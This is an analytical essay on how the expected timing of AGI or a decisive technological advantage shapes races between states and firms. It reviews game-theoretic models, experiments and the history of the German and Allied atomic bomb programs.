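Suppose two countries face a prisoner's dilemma every round and know that AGI will arrive in round ten. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so both accelerate. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they know that holding back then won't lead the other to hold back in round ten, and they accelerate in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round one. It also applies if both are certain only that AGI will arrive by 2040 at the latest, in which case the reasoning starts from 2040. The argument requires the last round to be a true prisoner's dilemma. If c is high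 enough for mutual restraint to be an equilibrium in that round, each side can still threaten to accelerate at the end, and cooperation need not collapse.

An open-ended race has no last round from which to reason backward. Suppose Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's original payoffs (4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do) recur each round, and each side will race forever once the other has raced. A side that breaks restraint gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so both sides can sustain restraint if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. This is an instance of the Folk Theorem, which implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in an open-ended game. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium.

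An AGI race is harder to keep peaceful than this, because a country that accelerates may win before its rival can respond. Abraham and colleagues work out what happens when both countries promise restraint and both accelerate permanently after the first violation. Restraint then holds if

c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

If AGI is very unlikely in any one round, the term with p/(1 − p) outweighs all the others, so a country's choice depends on whether C exceeds D. The payoff from accelerating alone matters little, because a country could do that for only one round.

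This can make restraint hold in the case where no wait was long enough. Suppose c is still 10, and a country's interim return is 5 if both hold back, 6 if it accelerates alone and 4 if both accelerate. With the threat in place, restraint holds whenever the chance of AGI per round is below about 62 percent. But if customers reward faster progress by everyone, so that each country earns 6 when both accelerate and 7 when it accelerates alone, restraint holds only for average waits between about two and eight rounds. If AGI is nearer than that, the chance to grab it is too tempting, and if it is further away, the countries give up too much income by holding back.

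All of this assumes that each side quickly notices a violation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a longer delay before a firm's internal progress becomes visible makes a slower pace harder to sustain. Repeated play may not help at all if countries can also sabotage each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a game that leads to mutual sabotage when played once, and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse.

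People also don't reason backward as strictly as the theory requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa saw this in informal experiments by 1951, even with tutored subjects. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) combined earlier experiments with a new one. They found that the game's payoffs and length affect how much people cooperate at the start, although backward induction implies that players would never cooperate in these games. They also found the earlier evidence inconclusive on whether cooperation declines as players gain experience. A known date for AGI would therefore make restraint harder, but probably not impossible.

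### How far is far?

Neither model gives the length of a round in months or years. In the race of Han and colleagues, mutual safety becomes possible at 7,400 steps, which would take about 20 years if each step took a day and about 140 years if each took a week.

The size of the prize matters even more. With a prize ten times larger, mutual safety becomes possible at about 74,000 steps instead of 7,400. In the RAND example, raising A − B from 80 to 800 lengthens the wait needed for restraint from seven rounds to 151. With a known date and a 10 percent discount rate, the same increase added only about 20 years. Since a decisive advantage is by definition enormous, both models imply that actors will treat it like a near prize unless they expect it to be extremely far off.

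That implication might seem to result from leaving out discounting. Abraham and colleagues describe A as a present value, but they don't reduce it when the expected wait grows. Surprisingly, this makes no difference to the seven-round limit. Suppose each country values the next round at a fraction d of the current one. For countries that stick to one speed, the value of the race becomes

q = ((1 − p)u + pv)/(1 − pd)

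The denominator is the same for both speeds, so discounting lowers the value of both but doesn't change which speed is better. As in Lee and Wilde's race, this holds only if there are no large up-front costs.

Discounting does weaken threats, because the punishment comes later. In the example where restraint held if the chance of AGI per round was at most 62 percent, discounting each round by 10 percent lowers that limit to 57 percent.

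The RAND model makes a more doubtful assumption that accelerating affects only who reaches AGI first, not how soon it arrives. The chance of AGI in each round is fixed. If that chance instead rises as research accumulates, a country might hold back for years and then accelerate. Suppose accelerating has the same payoffs as in the seven-round example, a country can change speed every round, and neither side makes threats. The country would hold back while the chance is 2 percent and accelerate once it passes 1/7.

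Han and colleagues' model is also more about safety than spending, since racers in it can go faster only by skipping precautions. It therefore supports the intensity version of the timing claim for risk-taking, but it doesn't imply that a company expecting AGI in 2050 will have a smaller budget than one expecting it in 2028. Han and colleagues list further limits: unsafe work might delay the prize by damaging public trust, and AGI might require winning several races of different lengths.

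Later work has varied the horizon in only a few ways. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, compared races of 100 and a million steps again, this time in networks where a few developers have many rivals and most have few. Unsafe behavior was less common in both races than when everyone competed with everyone, but it barely changed on a grid where all developers had the same number of rivals. How much corner-cutting a near prize produces can therefore depend on who competes with whom.

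Gan varies the length of the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main example, takeoff lasts 18 months and labs put half of their computing power into research. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months and competition is equally strong, labs race faster. This fits the intensity version, though it concerns the end of a race rather than an AGI date decades away. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play an open-ended race that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, but they did not vary its expected length.

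In the RAND model, both countries also agree about the odds. If one instead expected AGI in five rounds and the other in twelve, with the payoffs of the seven-round example, the first would accelerate whatever its rival did. The second would hold back if the first did, but because the first accelerates, the second does too. It would let its rival go ahead only if it expected AGI to take at least 17 rounds.

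## What changes when a rival might get there first?

An actor with no rival can start a project when it suits it best. If a rival might start first and take the prize, the actor may begin earlier than it would like, which economists call preemption. A race can therefore start early even when the prize is a long way off. But an actor may also respond by holding back, giving up or trying to stop the rival.

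### Starting before the best date

When the cost of a new technology is falling, each firm wants to wait before adopting it but also wants to be first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analyzed this conflict in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*.

Suppose a project is worth 100 on the day it starts. Starting it today would cost 200, but the cost falls continuously by 15 percent a year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. An actor that starts in year t makes a profit, in today's terms, of

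e^(−0.05t) × (100 − 200 × e^(−0.15t))

Starting today would lose 100. After 4.6 years the cost has fallen to 100, and the actor would break even. Waiting longer is still better, because each further year saves about 20 percent of the cost (15 percent from the lower price and 5 percent from paying later), while delaying a prize of 100 loses only about 5. The yearly saving equals the yearly loss when the cost reaches 25, after 13.9 years. Starting then gives a profit of 75, which is worth 37.5 today.

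The incentives change when there is an identical rival and whoever starts first takes the whole prize. If one competitor plans to start after 13.9 years, the other can win by starting a week earlier. The first then has a reason to start a week before that, and this continues until the start date reaches 4.6 years, when starting first no longer brings any profit. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) describes the same outcome in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, where the leader enters so much earlier than a monopolist would that it gains nothing by leading.

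So far we have assumed that the project pays off as soon as it starts. If the payoff instead comes ten years later, the project is worth only 61 on its first day, and both start dates move later.

| When the payoff arrives | A lone actor starts after | Two rivals start after |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 13.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 10 years after the start | 17.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 30 years after the start | 23.9 years | 14.6 years |

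A longer delay between the start and the payoff postpones the race but doesn't prevent it. Each extra year of delay makes the race start only four months later, because the falling cost soon makes up for the lower value of the prize. Rivalry brings the start forward by 9.2 years in every row. If the cost falls at a yearly rate g and the discount rate is r, the difference is (1/g) × ln(1 + g/r), which doesn't depend on the size of the prize or the length of the delay.

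If the prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100, two rivals start today even if the payoff comes 32 years later, whereas a lone actor would wait about nine years before starting.

This result is a problem for the necessity version of the timing claim, but it depends on the cost falling forever. If the cost never fell below 40, nobody would start a project whose prize of 100 came more than about 18 years later, because the prize would be worth less than 40 at the start. The case also leaves out any catastrophe the race itself might cause.

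Actors have less reason to preempt each other when the runner-up also gets something. Suppose the second actor can later start a smaller project, worth 40 at its start, without reducing the leader's 100. If the cost falls in the same way, the best time to start that project is in 20 years, which makes it worth 11 today. Neither actor wants to lead unless leading is also worth at least 11 today, so the race begins after 5.7 years instead of 4.6. If the second project is worth 80 at its start, the race begins after 8.3 years. In both cases the leader and the follower end up equally well off. Fudenberg and Tirole prove this result for two firms but not for larger groups.

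They also find that if the gain from preempting is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt late. A decisive advantage makes that gain close to as large as it can be, because it leaves the runner-up with very little. But if Christiano is right that new technologies usually spread, coming second in AI is worth a good deal, and there is less reason to hurry.

The second mover can do better than the first. Smirnov and Wait give the example of a phone maker that waits and launches a better handset, perhaps at a lower cost. They also point out that models of this kind usually assume that each firm knows all the payoffs and sees at once when the other has moved. An actor that can't see what its rival is doing may start early because it fears a program that doesn't exist, as the Allies did when they feared a German atomic bomb.

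### When both sides hold back

If the value of the prize is uncertain, waiting not only lowers the cost but also lets an actor decide not to invest if the prize turns out to be small. A rival makes waiting riskier, but Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, finds that having a rival can also make both sides wait longer than either would alone.

Weeds starts from Loury's race, in which a firm pays once for a laboratory and then has a constant chance of success each year, but lets the value of the prize rise and fall unpredictably. Suppose a laboratory costs 100 and succeeds at a rate of 5 percent a year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. A lone firm would break even if it started when the prize was worth 200. By Weeds's formula, it should wait until the prize is worth 373 if that value typically moves by 20 percent a year, and until 853 if it moves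 by 50 percent.

With two firms, the timing depends on how much the prize's value fluctuates. If it fluctuates by 20 percent, one firm starts when the prize is worth 243, much earlier than a lone firm would, and the other follows at 467. If it fluctuates by 50 percent, both can wait until the prize is worth about 1,280, which is later than a lone firm would start.

Each firm holds back because starting would bring its rival in sooner. Once one firm has started, it might win at any time, so the other has less to gain by waiting to learn more about the prize. A firm that foresees this may prefer not to start the race. Weeds compares the two firms to distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until someone breaks away near the end.

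In Weeds's numerical results, firms are more likely to wait together if the prize is more volatile, the yearly chance of success is lower or the discount rate is higher. A lower chance of success means a longer expected time to success, so the effect of the success rate supports the likelihood version of the timing claim. Impatience also favors restraint in this model, even though the winner takes the whole prize.

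This restraint is fragile. Whenever waiting together is an equilibrium, one firm starting early is also an equilibrium, and a firm may start just because it fears the other is about to. When firms wait together, they eventually invest at the same moment, so a long quiet period ends in a burst of research.

Firms in the model also learn about the prize by waiting. An AI company may learn more by building a system and seeing what it can do, which would make waiting less attractive. If success comes very quickly once work begins, the leader starts as soon as it can break even, as in the case with the falling cost.

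### When the laggard gives up

A rival's lead can also end a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with experience. The prize is large enough to reward one firm but not two, so if both compete, they lose money until one has enough experience to break even against an active rival.

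The firm that started earlier is the first to reach the point where it has no reason to quit, and the other firm must then quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower drops out on the first day, even if it is only a week behind and has almost as good a chance of winning.

A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. If the work has two stages, a lucky follower may finish the first stage before the leader does, and the former leader may then drop out. A follower can also catch up if the leader learns of its progress only after a delay. Vickers describes a version with such a delay, in which each firm can move zero, one or two steps per period. A firm two or more steps behind drops out. If it is one step behind and the finish is close enough, it sometimes quits and sometimes sprints. When the firms are level and near the finish, both sprint.

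Secrecy therefore keeps laggards in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues find that as the delay shrinks to zero, even a tiny lead is again enough to drive the other firm out.

When the prize is a decisive advantage, the most doubtful assumption is that it is too small for both competitors to expect a gain from racing. If the prize is so large that each side would gain on average from racing to the end, then racing is better for each whatever the other does, and a small lead deters neither. A state that expects a rival's victory to end its independence also has more to lose by quitting than a firm that misses out on a patent.

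Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, allow the two sides to differ. Their players take turns spending money to move toward a finishing line. Who gives up depends on how far each has to go, how much each values the prize, how efficiently each makes progress and how heavily each discounts the future. Once one player is far enough ahead on these measures combined, the other stops spending, and the winner continues at the pace it would have chosen without a rival. So a contest that looks like a race may have involved very little hurrying in response to a competitor.

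Vickers gives an example of what "far enough ahead" can mean. In it, going twice as fast requires four times the spending, and both players have the same discount rate. A player that values the prize four times as much as its rival then wins even if it starts almost twice as far from the finish. The rival gives up because it knows the other player would outspend it.

The same example shows how far from the prize a player with no rival would be willing to start. Suppose spending 1 a year buys one unit of progress a year, and the prize is worth 100. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the player would start from up to about 45 units away. At 20 percent, the limit falls to 22. If the prize is 30 units from both players, the impatient one never starts, and the patient one advances alone and without hurry. Here the necessity version of the timing claim holds for each player, but predicting a race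 requires knowing both players' windows.

These players know exactly how much progress their money buys. When progress depends partly on luck, players who fall behind tend to slow down instead of stopping. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows. Vickers also models a race with several stages, where firms compete hardest when they are close together and have few stages left. This supports the intensity version of the claim, since effort rises as the prize gets nearer.

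News about a rival can therefore either ease a race or intensify it. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states that can trade safety for speed in building a dangerous military technology. They find that revealing each side's capabilities can lower risk if the states learn that they are far apart, or raise it if they learn that they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, as it would if the winner gained a decisive advantage.

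### Stopping the rival instead

Some actors care less about winning than about keeping someone else from winning. Vickers analyzes a race in which one side's only aim is to block the other, and finds that this aim gives that side a strategic advantage. The blocking side in his model is a firm protecting a monopoly, which still has to compete by doing research, whereas a state can also use force.

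*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that may try to develop nuclear weapons and a rival that can only estimate its progress. If they cannot reach a deal, the rival waits until the program seems close to success and then attacks. Because its estimates can be wrong, the rival may attack a program that was not close, or discover too late that the other state has the bomb. Bas and Coe report that a program's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most historical dealings between states seeking the bomb and potential attackers.

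Waiting can make sense because the rival may abandon its program. Suppose an attack would do the watching state 30 units of harm and a rival's bomb would do it 200. Each year in which the program doesn't succeed, there is a 10 percent chance that the rival abandons it. Ignoring discounting, waiting is better than attacking as long as the chance of success in the coming year is below 1.7 percent. If an attack would do 100 units of harm instead, the threshold rises to 9 percent. The state therefore has more reason to attack a program that is almost finished than a distant one, and it attacks earlier if attacking would do it less harm.

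States have carried out such attacks. In the introduction to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than ten military strikes on nuclear programs and notes that many of the targets were "peaceful" programs under international inspection.

Timing also affects whether the two sides can make a deal. In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when it seems close to success, and least likely in between. A late deal has to offer the developing state more, and the watching state enforces it by threatening immediate conflict instead of sanctions. If the developing state expects a generous late offer, it will turn down an early one and keep working.

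Bas and Coe's 2016 model implies that delaying nuclear programs or monitoring them better may encourage states to pursue the bomb. Perhaps a slower program gives the state monitoring it less reason to attack, which makes pursuing the bomb safer. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the work in the Chicago Policy Review, includes sabotage and missile defense among the measures that could have such effects. It also notes that a policy may discourage one state but encourage another.

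Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the idea of preventive action to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that states can deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any such attempt, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, with strikes on data centers. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The date when a state expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage matters a great deal, because sabotage has to happen before then.

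If a rival makes a believable threat to destroy the project before it pays off, the prize becomes less attractive. In the case with the falling cost, a 40 percent chance of this happening would postpone the race to about 8 years, roughly as much as a ten-year delay in the payoff would. But a state that expects to be attacked only when it seems close to success also has a reason to hide its progress and hurry through the final stage.

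*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains several arguments that bear on whether such deterrence would work. A state has to know when a rival is getting close. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking a rival's work would require intrusive access to its economic and military secrets. A state with poor information may attack too late, or attack a commercial project.

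Karl Mueller considers how a state could avert an attack on its own AGI program. It could harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer reassurance by being more open or sharing technology. Retaliation is hard to threaten credibly when the attack may be covert sabotage that nobody can trace. Such sabotage is therefore more tempting, but it may also be less useful as a deterrent, since a state that hides its role in an attack cannot easily use the attack as a warning.

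James Fearon thinks AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or build a perfect defense against them. The loser of an AGI race could then still deter an invasion, so it would have less reason to start a war over the winner's data centers. Mueller's reply to this kind of argument is that leaders act on what they believe, so they may attack if they think a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them, even if gaining that ability is impossible.

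The contributors also disagree about whether a short race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that competitive pressure already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the harm from doing so grows as AI becomes more capable. Both could be right, since a faster race could shorten the dangerous period but still increase the total risk if it made each month much more dangerous.

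### How people behave in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people respond to a rival's position in the way models suggest they might. Their main analysis included 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied.

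Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback in which the winner would lose everything it had earned. For a player who was unsafe in every round, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who was unsafe half the time faced half that chance. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew which would be the last.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. In another planned test, they found that people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict unsafe development.

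The scoring may help explain the first result. Suppose the rival plays safe in all nine rounds of a race. A player who does the same ties and gets 59 in total, including half the prize. A player who chooses unsafe just once wins the whole prize, unless that choice makes them lose everything. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the chance of that is only 10 percent, and the player gets 99 on average. With a maximum of 60 percent, the average is 103. The two groups therefore faced very different risks only if they chose unsafe often.

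Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing behavior that their original model hadn't predicted. Unsafe choices seem to have been more common in that group than in the other two, although the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

Their more interesting findings come from analyses they had not planned in advance. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development more than doubled if the opponent had done so in the previous round. This is what one would expect if racing spreads from one side to the other. But the evidence isn't conclusive. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had originally planned, the effect of the opponent's last move was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

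The evidence about falling behind is weaker, even though the paper's title emphasizes it. When both players had just chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out the participant's first move (p = 0.113). In simpler analyses, which did not let the effect of position depend on the players' last moves, the association was reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so these associations do not show that one move caused the next.

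The experiment provides little evidence about whether people who fall behind give up, because participants could not save money by quitting. They could only continue safely or take more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han note in their review of earlier tournament experiments that people often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low or the winner takes a larger share of the prize. An AI company that falls behind may likewise cut safety work before it cuts its budget.

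The experiment also doesn't test the timing claim, because every group faced the same rule for when the race would end. A player could earn between about 5 and 22 over nine rounds, compared with a prize of 100. In Han and colleagues' model, all the groups were therefore in an early race, where the prize outweighs everything else.

Fernández Domingos and Han cite a patent-race experiment, published by Daniel Zizzo in 2002, in which people competed repeatedly under uncertainty about the technology. Embrey and colleagues combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that varied the length of the game, but the players weren't racing to a finish line. A direct test would give some pairs a race of about nine rounds and others one of about ninety, or promise some winners their money next week and others next year.

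## Did the expected length of the war decide who built the atomic bomb?

In 1939, physicists in several countries realized that splitting uranium atoms might make a very powerful bomb possible. During the Second World War, German officials concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect it, and did not try to build one. But the United States went ahead even though its forecast of the time needed was not much shorter than Germany's, and the Soviet Union began its main effort when the war was almost over.

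### Germany asks for a date

Army Ordnance, the office that developed the German army's weapons, took control of the country's uranium research around the start of the war. For two years it set no deadline. In *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, the historian Mark Walker (2005) explains that most Germans thought they had already won, so the army did not need a new kind of weapon.

That changed when the German advance stalled in the Russian winter. On December 5, 1941, two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Army Ordnance called in the directors of the research institutes and asked, for the first time, when nuclear weapons would be ready and whether they could help decide the war. It asked because it now had to concentrate on projects that would produce results within nine months, according to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023).

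Most officers probably expected the war to last much longer than nine months. The army's deadline was stricter than the end of the war, because a new weapon had to arrive in time to relieve its troops.

The scientists were vague about dates. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had discussed only a nuclear reactor, not explosives, in a report of November 27. The reactor needed several tonnes of heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons. Heisenberg thought Germany could not produce it on a large scale in 1942 without many more workers.

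In February 1942, the army physicist Kurt Diebner and several colleagues finished a long review of the project. They guessed that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive. The explosive could be either U-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, or a new element (now called plutonium) that a reactor would produce. They planned to start developing an explosive only after an experimental reactor was running, and they did not yet have the materials to build the reactor.

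Army Ordnance concluded that neither side could win the war with nuclear weapons and handed the project to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body. Emil Leeb, who headed Army Ordnance at the time, wrote in 1947 that the office had not expected the available research resources to produce a bomb during the war. Leeb had reason to make the decision look sensible afterward, but his explanation agrees with Walker's account. It is good evidence for the timing claim because Leeb was a decision-maker and gave the date as the reason.

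The Germans believed that neither side would have a bomb in time to affect the war, so they also saw no need to build one before the Americans did. We therefore can't infer from their decision whether a government that thought its enemy was close to a bomb would still have held back because it expected its own to come too late.

### What Speer heard in June 1942

Losing the army's backing put the scientists at risk of going to the front. The military called up two of them, and Heisenberg and a colleague had to use their connections to get the orders reversed. To keep their exemptions, the scientists had to make the work sound important without promising a weapon they couldn't deliver.

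On June 4, 1942, Heisenberg spoke to Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, and other senior officials. Walker quotes Heisenberg as saying that reactors might one day lead to explosives a million times as powerful as existing ones. Heisenberg added that such developments usually took a long time, but that if the war with America went on for several more years, atomic energy might suddenly decide it.

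Speer concluded that the bomb would not be ready. The Nuclear Museum quotes his later recollection that the technical groundwork for production would have taken at least two years, even with maximum support. In his 1969 memoir, Speer wrote that he asked the physicists again about dates and they told him he could count on nothing for three or four years. Heisenberg gave a longer estimate in a later interview, reproduced by Stadt Haigerloch, the town where the last German reactor experiment took place. He allowed one to three years to make the heavy water and another three to make the plutonium, so the scientists could tell the government with a clear conscience that a bomb was not possible "within five years or so".

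These figures all come from recollections, and both men knew by then how long the Americans had taken. But the pessimism was justified. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) count about three years from the formal start of the American project in August 1942 to its first four bombs, after roughly three years of preliminary research. A German program that began in June 1942 and moved as fast as the American one would have produced its first bombs in the summer of 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May.

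Popp and colleagues think that Germany would have had a small chance of building a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined program by about the middle of 1940. But Germany had just defeated France, and the war looked too short for it to need a bomb. By 1942, the expected length of the war discouraged a German bomb program for a different reason, which was that the army could not wait for one.

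### The money went to rockets

Speer let the uranium research continue and, according to Walker's later book *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), decided to support it generously. The support was generous for laboratory research but small compared with two other wartime programs.

| Program | Approximate cost | Workforce |
|---|---|---|
| German uranium project, 1939–45 | 10 million marks | Fewer than 100 |
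| German V-2 rocket | 2 billion marks | About 60,000 prisoners and forced laborers, plus engineers |
| American atomic bomb project | 2 billion dollars | About 125,000 at its peak |

Germany spent about 200 times as much on the V-2 as on uranium. About 20,000 of the prisoners and forced laborers in the V-2 program died. One of the main German reactor groups, in Leipzig, consisted of a physicist, a technician and the physicist's wife, a lawyer who worked as his assistant.

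The V-2 rocket is hard to explain by deadlines alone. Germany first fired V-2s at enemy cities in September 1944, more than two years after Speer's meeting with Heisenberg, so a strict nine-month rule would have ruled out the rocket as well. German leaders may have expected the rocket sooner, and they had better grounds for predicting a date than they did for the bomb. Popp and colleagues describe the V-2 as a step-by-step improvement of a known technology, whereas nobody had yet made a reactor work. A state can be willing to wait two years for a weapon it is fairly sure of getting, but not for one that may never work.

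Citing Speer's memoir, Popp and colleagues also say that Speer started the V-2 program only after deciding that an atomic bomb was hopeless. If so, Germany gave up on the bomb partly because it chose another weapon instead, and not only because the bomb would take too long.

### Was the late date an honest forecast?

Walker thinks the officials made a reasonable judgment. In PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, he says Army Ordnance considered the research worth continuing in the laboratory but not worth expanding to the industrial scale that a bomb would require. On this view, Heisenberg and the others neither sabotaged the work nor pushed it as hard as they could have. The physicist Klaus Gottstein, who is more sympathetic to Heisenberg, also thinks the government dropped the military project because it was useless for winning the current war. If so, this is a clear case of a government holding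 back because it expected a weapon to take too long.

Popp and de Klerk, by contrast, argue that Germany never had a bomb program to cancel, and that the scientists avoided any success that might have led politicians to order one. They also suspect Army Ordnance of doing the same, because Leeb feared political interference and did not want a bomb program to take resources from more urgent weapons.

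In the spring of 1940, the chemist Paul Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice for an experiment that might have demonstrated a chain reaction, the self-sustaining process behind both reactors and bombs. He needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide, but Diebner and Heisenberg agreed to send only 185 kilograms. Germany later took 370 tonnes from Belgium but gave none of it to the researchers. When Speer offered to build cyclotrons, which were needed to make the first traces of plutonium, Heisenberg declined, citing a lack of experience. After the war, Heisenberg said the group had feared someone would tell them to "go for the atomic bomb".

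The scientists also had a selfish reason to avoid promising a bomb. Abraham Esau, who ran the project before and after Diebner, warned them that talking too much about one might put them behind barbed wire for the next two years, and that they might be lost if they had nothing to show at the end.

But the case for a deliberate strategy is weaker than Popp and de Klerk suggest. They reason that so many missed opportunities, all of which delayed the work, cannot be a coincidence, but a small project that nobody considered urgent would also miss many opportunities. They also count the choice of heavy water over graphite as a dubious decision that delayed the project by two years. In the 2026 paper they wrote with the physicist Bruce Cameron Reed, however, they call that choice correct because German graphite contained too many impurities.

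The scientists did not hide the possibility of a bomb either. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, had applied by 1941 for a patent describing a plutonium bomb. Heisenberg told officials about nuclear explosives in February 1942 and again in June. The scientists' later claims of reluctance are also suspect. After the war, the British held ten of them in a country house and secretly recorded their conversations. On hearing of Hiroshima, Weizsäcker said that they had failed because they had not wanted to succeed. According to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Erich Bagge, another of the ten, called it absurd for Weizsäcker to say this, since it was not true of all of them.

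Even if Popp and de Klerk are right, Speer and the generals turned down the bomb because they thought it would come too late, so the timing claim would still hold for them. But in that case the forecast would not be an independent cause, because the people who supplied it wanted to discourage a program, and experts who fear being ordered to build something have a reason to make it sound far away.

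A shortage of resources may also explain the decision. The American plants that separated U-235 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion, which Popp and colleagues put at three times the cost of the V-2. By the end of the war the plants used nearly 1 percent of American electricity, equal to about 3 percent of what Germany generated in 1943. Heisenberg said after Hiroshima that the German scientists would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask their government for 120,000 men.

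Plutonium would have been much cheaper. Popp and colleagues put the cost of the American plutonium works at about half that of the V-2. In their 2023 paper, Popp and de Klerk had estimated that the first few plutonium bombs would have cost Germany only 100 million marks, a twentieth as much as the rocket. Though far apart, both estimates suggest that a country that could afford the V-2 could have afforded to attempt a plutonium bomb. Speer's offer of cyclotrons also suggests that money was not the only obstacle.

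Scarcity and timing are hard to separate, because a larger budget might have brought the date of a German bomb forward. Leeb's statement was about what Germany could do with the resources available, and the officials were asking when a bomb would be ready at a price they were willing to pay.

Scientific mistakes could have made the bomb seem further off to German scientists than it was. Heisenberg at first pictured it as a kind of exploding reactor, and Popp and colleagues find no German work on the fast-neutron reaction in U-235 that makes a uranium bomb explode. They think the lack of a sound theory of the bomb was the most important obstacle. Walker is less sure that the scientists misunderstood the bomb. He attributes much of their confusion after Hiroshima to a lack of information and a desperate wish to believe that the Americans had not completely outdone them.

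If errors made the bomb look further off, that doesn't weaken the timing claim, which is about what people believe. But if nobody had worked out how a bomb would function, officials had no real forecast to act on. They may have rejected the bomb more because the idea was vague than because it seemed far off.

### The same question in Britain, America and Japan

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, explained in a memorandum how fast neutrons could produce an explosion in nearly pure U-235. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to investigate, and in July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and that it expected the material for the first one by the end of 1943. Its report, as published by the Nuclear Museum, estimated that a plant that could supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million and recommended that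 "every effort should be made" to build them.

On any reasonable forecast, the war would still be going at the end of 1943. But the committee also argued that the work would not be wasted if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon. By that reasoning, the bomb was worth pursuing even if it took much longer than the war.

The forecast was also badly wrong. The Americans did not have enough U-235 for a bomb until the summer of 1945, and Oak Ridge cost about 60 times as much as the plant the committee had described, though the Americans built several kinds of plant at once. Heisenberg's pessimism was closer to the truth, but the optimistic forecast did more to bring about a bomb. Britain did not build the plant during the war, and many of its scientists joined the American project instead.

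In the United States, fear of a German bomb came well before a serious program, and the first official responses were modest. When a physicist approached the Navy in March 1939, it expressed interest and asked to stay informed, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about uranium followed in August, and Roosevelt appointed an advisory committee that autumn.

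In May 1941, a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reviewed the military uses of uranium. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, Compton expected the most immediate use, scattering radioactive material over enemy territory, to be possible no earlier than 1943. The committee still thought of bombs in terms of slow neutrons, and no crash program followed. That changed after a British report described a bomb that existing aircraft could carry and that might be ready in about two years. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American program, credits the report with helping the effort to "turn the corner".

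This is close to the best kind of evidence for the timing claim. Americans had feared a German bomb since 1939, but the program grew only after they received a believable date for when a bomb could be ready. But the British report also convinced them that a bomb would work, so they may have responded to better odds of success as much as to an earlier date.

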